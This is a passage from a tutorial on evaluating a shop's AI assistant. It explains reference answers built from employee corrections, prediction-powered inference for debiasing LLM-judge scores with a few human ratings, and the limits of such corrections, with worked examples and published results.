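| A correct reply that adds "but we can always make an exception" | Fail |

Checking the judge takes a fair number of each kind of control. If the judge makes no mistakes on 20 controls, its true error rate on similar replies could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With no mistakes on 81 controls, the upper limit is about 4%.

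### From a correction to a reference

When an employee gives a reply a 2 and writes what it should have said, that correction can also become a reference answer. *Collect feedback and build datasets*, from Databricks, describes how to reuse such a correction. A reviewer opens the record of a real conversation, adds the correct answer as an expectation and saves the record to a test dataset. Reviewers don't need to be developers to do this.

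Saving employees' corrections as references takes little extra work and covers questions that customers really ask, but a correction usually mixes facts with the employee's taste. An employee might write, "I'm so sorry! Opened headphones can't come back after 30 days, but the warranty still covers any defects." The returns limit comes from the shop's policy. The apology is the employee's style, and colleagues may disagree about whether mentioning the warranty is helpful. If the shop saves the whole correction as the expected answer, a strict judge will keep failing correct replies that leave out the apology or the warranty.

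It would be safer to save only the facts that the policy supports, along with the employee's name and the version of the policy. If the employee thinks every refusal should mention the warranty, the shop can ask several colleagues before making that a criterion. The shop can also apply FrontierCode's check by having a second employee write an equally good reply in a different way. If that reply fails when graded against the new reference, the reference is too narrow.

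Test cases made from corrections also misrepresent overall quality, because most of them come from replies that went wrong. An assistant that answers 95% of questions correctly would score close to 0 on a dataset made only of its own failures. The next version may score 90% on the same dataset just because developers fixed those particular replies. The shop can use these cases to check that old mistakes don't return, but it needs a random sample of questions to measure how often the assistant is right.

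## How can a few ratings correct many automatic scores?

Suppose the shop's LLM judge scores all 1,000 replies a day from 1 to 5, and an employee rates 20 of them, chosen at random. After ten days the shop has 10,000 judge scores and 200 human ratings. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, their average has a 95% margin of error of about 0.14 points. The judge's average has a margin of about 0.02, but that margin covers only random error. If the judge scores replies half a point too high on average, scoring more replies won't reduce that error.

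Prediction-powered inference uses the few human ratings to remove the bias from the many automatic scores. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) described an early form of it for summaries and answers to questions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues named the method in a 2023 article in *Science*.

### The estimate, step by step

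1. Average the automatic scores on the unrated replies.
2. On each rated reply, subtract the automatic score from the human rating, and average these gaps.
3. Add the two averages.

With $L$ rated replies, $U$ unrated ones, human ratings $Y$ and automatic scores $F$, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{U}\sum_{\text{unrated}} F_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{rated}} (Y_j - F_j).$$

Here is a very small example, with four rated replies:

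| Rated reply | Human | Judge | Human minus judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| D | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Average | 2.75 | 4.00 | −1.25 |

The judge gives eight unrated replies 4, 3, 5, 2, 4, 3, 4 and 3, an average of 3.50. Subtracting the gap on the rated replies gives an estimate of $3.50 - 1.25 = 2.25$. The judge's own average over all twelve replies is 3.67, which is much too high if that gap is typical.

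The estimate is also lower than the human average of 2.75 because it corrects for which replies the employee happened to rate. The judge scored the rated replies half a point higher than the unrated ones (4.00 against 3.50), which suggests that the rated replies were better than usual.

### The weight λ and why the bias cancels

A poor judge's scores contain a lot of noise, and the estimate above takes in all of it. *PPI++*, a later paper by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, added a weight $\lambda$ that controls how much the automatic scores count:

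$$\hat\mu_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unrated}} F_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{rated}} (Y_j - \lambda F_j) = \bar{Y} + \lambda\left(\bar{F}_{\text{unrated}} - \bar{F}_{\text{rated}}\right).$$

The judge's bias cancels out on the right-hand side. If the shop chose the rated replies at random, the judge's average is the same on both groups apart from chance, so the bracket is zero on average. A judge that scores half a point too high adds half a point to both terms, which leaves their difference unchanged. The bias cancels for any fixed $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$ the shop ignores the judge, and with $\lambda = 1$ it gets the first formula. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the example gives $2.75 + 0.5 \times (3.50 - 4.00) = 2.50$.

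The same argument applies to a judge or metric that uses references. If some references are out of date, the automatic scores on those questions will be wrong in both groups. A bad reference therefore makes the automatic scores less useful but doesn't bias the corrected average, as long as the people rating the replies don't rely on it too.

The best $\lambda$ depends on how closely the two kinds of score move together:

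$$\lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,F)}{(1+L/U)\operatorname{Var}(F)}.$$

On the four rated replies, the covariance is 1 and the variance of the judge's scores is 4/3, so $\lambda^* = 1/(1.5 \times 4/3) = 0.5$. Four ratings are far too few to estimate $\lambda^*$ reliably, but the calculation is the same with 200. The judge could also use a scale from 0 to 100, since $\lambda$ would shrink to match. Even a metric that falls as human ratings rise is useful, because $\lambda$ can be negative.

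The cancellation depends on how the shop gets its ratings. If the employee rates only replies that customers complained about, and the judge overrates those more than usual, the correction will be too large for the other replies. If the shop has tuned the judge's prompt on the 200 rated replies, the correction will be too small, because the gap on those replies will be smaller than on new ones. If the shop switches to another judge model halfway through, it also needs the new model's scores for the rated replies.

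### The squared-correlation rule

How many human ratings does this save? Let $\rho$ be the correlation between human and automatic scores, and $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_F$ their standard deviations. The rated and unrated replies are separate samples, so the variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu_\lambda) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{L} - \frac{2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_F}{L} + \lambda^2\sigma_F^2\left(\frac{1}{L}+\frac{1}{U}\right).$$

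This is a quadratic in $\lambda$. Substituting $\lambda^*$ gives its minimum:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu_{\lambda^*}) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{L}\left(1 - \frac{U}{L+U}\,\rho^2\right).$$

The factor outside the bracket is the variance of the human average alone. When $U$ is much larger than $L$, the bracket is about $1-\rho^2$, so $L$ ratings combined with the automatic scores give about the same variance as $L/(1-\rho^2)$ ratings alone. The share of ratings saved is therefore about $\rho^2$.

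The share of ratings saved is the square of the correlation, so it falls faster than the correlation does. A correlation of 0.9 saves 81% of the ratings, 0.7 saves 49% and 0.3 saves only 9%. If the shop's judge has a correlation of 0.7 with its employees' ratings, 200 ratings combined with the judge's scores are as precise as about 385 ratings alone. The extra 185 ratings would have cost 740 dollars at 4 dollars each, while the judge costs 200 dollars for the ten days.

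To compare two systems, an evaluator takes the difference between their scores on the same input, for both human and automatic scores. The relevant correlation is then between the human and automatic differences, and it is usually lower than the correlation between scores for a single system. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, found that on one set of English-to-German translations, the average metric's correlation with human scores was 0.33 for a single system and 0.23 for score differences. This may be partly because automatic scores reflect how hard a passage is, which raises the single-system correlation, and taking differences removes most of that effect.

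Evaluators should still use the same inputs for both systems. Gao and colleagues calculated that using separate passages for each system would raise the variance of a comparison based on human scores alone by 16% to 181%, depending on the data set. With prediction-powered estimates, the variance would rise by 11% to 167%.

### Savings on real translations

Gao and colleagues calculated the savings for 25 to 35 metrics on each of six data sets from the WMT competitions, averaged over every pair of systems:

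| Data set | Best reference-based metric | Best reference-free metric | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 15.5% | 10.1% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | 13.5% | 7.0% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | 9.3% | 6.7% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | 14.9% | 18.6% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | 9.6% | 10.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | 12.4% | 6.9% | 7.9% | 4.3% |

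The best metrics on most of these data sets are versions of MetricX and COMET, which learn from human ratings. References helped on four of the six sets, but a reference-free metric did better on the two from 2023, by a clear margin for English to Chinese. The table doesn't show why, but uneven reference quality is one possible explanation.

These savings are small. Saving 15.5% of the ratings is equivalent to narrowing the confidence interval by about 8% with the same number of ratings. The best metrics in the table date from 2022 to 2024, and newer judges may do better, but nothing here suggests that a metric could replace most of the raters.

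The table also assumes far more unrated passages than rated ones. In the 2025 WMT competition, people rated about half of the texts, so $U/(L+U)$ was about one half. That cuts a 15% saving on the competition's roughly 2,100 paid hours of rating from about 315 hours to about 160. The organisers also picked the half on which the systems differed most, so the rated texts were not a random sample, and the simple formula could give a biased answer.

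A metric that ranks systems well doesn't necessarily save many ratings. On the Japanese–English data, the metric XLsim had the highest correlation with people's average scores for whole systems (0.987), but it saved 5.6% of the ratings, and 18 other metrics saved more. The saving depends on a metric's errors on single passages, which are hidden when scores are averaged over a thousand passages.

Gao and colleagues checked the rule by repeatedly drawing samples of passages and counting how many human scores each test needed to detect a real difference 80% of the time. Across metrics, the number of human scores saved correlated with the predicted share at 0.86 to 0.99.

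### What happens without the correction

Automatic scores without human ratings often give a precise but wrong answer. Gao and colleagues used scores from GEMBA, an LLM judge for translation, to build 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two systems. The intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference in human scores only about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals, which combine the same judge's scores with human ratings, contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from the human scores alone.

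Even a fairly good judge can produce a figure like 30%, because a constant bias of two and a half standard errors is enough. Adding more judge scores without correcting them makes the interval less likely to contain the truth, since the standard error shrinks but the bias doesn't. With four times as many passages, the standard error would halve, the same bias would be five standard errors, and the interval would contain the truth about once in a thousand times.

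*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) describes a comparison of three versions of a company's search engine, using 100 human labels and 8,400 judge labels. The judge scored all three too high, and its scores alone could not separate them. The corrected estimates ranked them, and a live test on customers then confirmed the order, with daily sales about 4% higher under the best version than under the old one. This is encouraging, though a random guess would get the order of three versions right one time in six.

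Divekar also reports the cost of the judge's labels. On a public test of product search, 30 human labels gave a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding 60,000 queries labelled by Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, reduced it to 3.50 and cost 946 dollars. By the variance formula, about 18 more human labels would have had the same effect, and most companies could buy those for less. Using only 3,000 of the judge's labels gave nearly the same standard error and, at the same price per query, would have cost about 47 dollars. Beyond about 100 unrated items for each rated one, more judge scores barely reduce the standard error.

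### Noisy raters limit the saving

Even a perfect metric can't save all the ratings, because it can't predict a rater's slips or moods. Chaganty and colleagues separated this noise from the metric's own errors. Let $\rho$ now be the correlation between the metric and the average rating that an item would get from a very large number of raters. Let $\gamma$ be the variance among raters of the same item, divided by the variance among items. With many unrated items, the share of ratings saved is

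$$1 - \frac{1-\rho^2+\gamma}{1+\gamma} = \frac{\rho^2}{1+\gamma}.$$

In their data, $\gamma$ was about 1 for the overall quality of news summaries and 0.95 for the correctness of answers, so a perfect metric would have saved about half of the ratings. The metrics they tested, including ROUGE, saved 7% to 13%. They also proved that, given only these correlations and variances, no other unbiased method can guarantee a lower variance. Saving more ratings therefore requires a better metric or less noisy ratings.

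ROUGE-L was a poor metric because it gave low scores to many correct answers. In the sample of answers to questions, 56% were correct but scored below 0.5.

Chaganty and colleagues reduced the noise by asking people to edit each summary until it was good and counting the changes, which lowered $\gamma$ from 1.00 to 0.36. But editing cost about 40 cents per summary, while scoring cost 15 cents. The cost of reaching a given precision, relative to how much the summaries vary, is proportional to the price per summary times $1-\rho^2+\gamma$, so editing is cheaper only if the metric's correlation $\rho$ is above about 0.99. With any metric that existed then, it would have been cheaper to buy more of the noisy scores.

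### Judges no better than the model they grade

LLM judges have improved a great deal since 2018, but so have the models they grade. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

A simple case shows where the half comes from. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, and the model is right with probability $a$, which is more than one half. Suppose also that the judge's verdicts are wrong at least as often as the model's answers are, though still better than random. The most useful judge that meets these conditions rejects every wrong answer and also rejects an equal number of right ones. Its squared correlation with the truth is

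$$\rho^2 = \frac{2a-1}{2a} = 1-\frac{1}{2a}.$$

For a model that is right 80% of the time, such a judge saves at most 37.5% of the labels, and for one that is right 95% of the time, at most 47%. The limit stays below 50% but approaches it as the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

The condition is most likely to hold when an evaluator uses an older judge to test a new model. Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in practice were even smaller than the theorem allows.

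A reference answer can get around the limit by making the judge more accurate than the model. Suppose the shop's assistant is right 80% of the time, and a judge with up-to-date references accepts 98% of its correct replies and 4% of its wrong ones. The squared correlation is 0.86, so the shop needs only about a seventh as many human checks. This works for questions about the shop's returns limit, which have one right answer, but it would not work for product descriptions.

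### Small samples

The formulas assume that the evaluator knows the variances and the covariance, but in practice these are estimated from the same few ratings. Gao and colleagues simulated two equally good systems with 800 unrated items and 20 rated ones. The standard test at the 5% level should have shown a significant difference between the systems 5% of the time. When the metric had a correlation of 0.7 with human ratings, it did so 10.4% of the time on normally distributed scores and 12.3% on scores with more extreme values. The error rates were lower, at 7% to 9%, with a worse metric that had a correlation of 0.3.

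The false positive rate of a permutation test stayed very close to 5%. The test first subtracts the metric's average difference from each of the metric's differences. For each item, it then randomly either flips the signs of both the human and metric differences or leaves both unchanged, and it recalculates the estimate with a new $\lambda$. Repeating the flips and the recalculation a thousand times shows how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the observed one. The test assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically, and it misses more real differences than the standard test, especially in small samples.

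So one day's 20 ratings are too few for the shop to use the standard test. It can wait until it has ten days' worth or use the permutation test.

### Correction from known error rates

If the judge gives only pass or fail verdicts, the shop can estimate how often it makes each kind of error and work backwards, as with the program that looked for faults in BIRD. Suppose the shop's 200 human checks found 10 wrong replies and 190 right ones. The judge flagged 8 of the wrong replies and 19 of the right ones, which is 80% and 10%. If it flags 13.5% of all the other replies, the estimated share of wrong replies is

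$$\frac{0.135-0.10}{0.80-0.10} = 5\%.$$

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a test of whether a system's failure rate is below a set limit. If the limit is 10%, an assistant exactly at the limit would have $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 17\%$ of its replies flagged, so to pass, an assistant must have clearly fewer flagged. If the shop knew the judge's error rates exactly, the threshold would be 16.4%, and its assistant, with 13.5% flagged, would pass easily. But the shop estimated those rates from only 200 replies, which lowers the threshold to 13.1%, so the assistant fails. It would pass a similar test based on the 200 human checks alone, because its failure rate in those checks was 5%, below that test's threshold of 6.5%.

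In this example, using the judge makes the test worse than leaving it out, though in a prediction-powered estimate the judge would still reduce the number of human ratings needed by about 20%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method has less power than prediction-powered ones, but it also describes the judge's errors, which helps an evaluator choose a better judge. For example, a shop that learns its judge flags 10% of correct replies can work on reducing those false flags.

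Error rates estimated from ten wrong replies can easily be far off. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate them together with the failure rate and keep them within a plausible range. This can bias the estimate somewhat but makes it vary less. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with other methods, and up to about 30% lower when they also grouped the replies by how confident the judge was. The gains were largest with few human labels.

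### How many items to rate, and which ones

The shop may want to plan its ratings before it buys them. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the problem as one of missing data. The judge scores all $N$ replies, and person $i$'s rating is missing unless the shop chose to pay for it. If the shop rates reply $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{all}} F_i + \sum_{\text{rated}} \frac{Y_i-F_i}{\pi_i}\right].$$

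If a reply had a one-in-ten chance of being rated, the gap between its human rating and its automatic score counts ten times, because the reply represents ten similar ones. Statisticians call this kind of estimate doubly robust, meaning that it is valid if either the automatic scores or the rating probabilities are right. Here the shop sets the probabilities itself, so it knows them.

If the shop would need $n^*$ ratings without a judge, the number it needs with one is

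$$n = \frac{N(1-\rho^2)}{N/n^*-\rho^2}.$$

In Kim's example, $n^*$ is 200 and $\rho^2$ is 0.70. The evaluator needs 65 human reviews with 2,000 judge scores, and 93 with 400. By the squared-correlation rule, it needs at least $200 \times 0.30 = 60$ human reviews, however many judge scores it has. The evaluator has to estimate $\rho^2$ from a pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, the study will include too few human reviews.

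The formula with $\pi_i$ also lets the shop rate more replies where the judge is weak. Kim considers 500 items on which the judge is good ($\rho^2 = 0.8$) and 500 on which it is poor ($\rho^2 = 0.3$). The most efficient plan uses 33 ratings for the first group and 61 for the second, 94 in all. Rating both groups at the same rate would take about 101, so the gain is modest. The bigger risk is rating more replies where the judge is good. A plan with 150 ratings for the first group and 45 for the second is no more precise than the 94-rating plan and uses about twice as many ratings.

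Public leaderboards go further and adjust which pairs of models they show as votes come in, for example by showing closely matched pairs more often. They have reason to use votes efficiently, because rankings can remain very uncertain. In October 2026, the votes for the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard were compatible with any rank from 1 to 29. But if the platform shows some pairs far more often than others, an ordinary analysis gives those pairs too much influence, and the ranking can depend on which pairs the platform chose as well as on voters' preferences.

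In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) correct for this by weighting each vote by the inverse of the probability that the platform would show that pair, and they add an LLM judge's predictions as described above. In their synthetic tests, this cut costs by up to 53% at the same precision, mainly because the platform could favour cheaper comparisons. They also proved that unless the judge is perfect, the platform has to keep choosing some pairs at random. If voters never see a certain pair again, nobody can measure how wrong the judge is about it.

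### Ratings as the standard of truth

All these methods define the right answer as what the human raters would say if they rated everything, so they carry over the raters' biases. The rater who had never seen the shop's policy gave 5 points to the polished reply that promised 60 days. A judge with the reference answer might give it 1. The method would then treat the 4-point difference as the judge's error and raise the judge's scores for other replies.

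This can make an accurate estimate wrong. Suppose customers approve 73% of an assistant's replies, although only half are correct. An automatic judge that is given the policy might correctly report 50%. Correcting that figure with the customers' ratings would move it to about 73%, with a narrower confidence interval than the ratings alone would give.

More judge scores can't help either if the shop's few raters happen to be lenient, and the interval doesn't allow for that.

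The shop can avoid the worst of this by correcting each kind of score with ratings from people who can judge it. It could correct the judge's accuracy scores with ratings from employees who check the answers against the policy, and the courtesy scores with ratings from customers.
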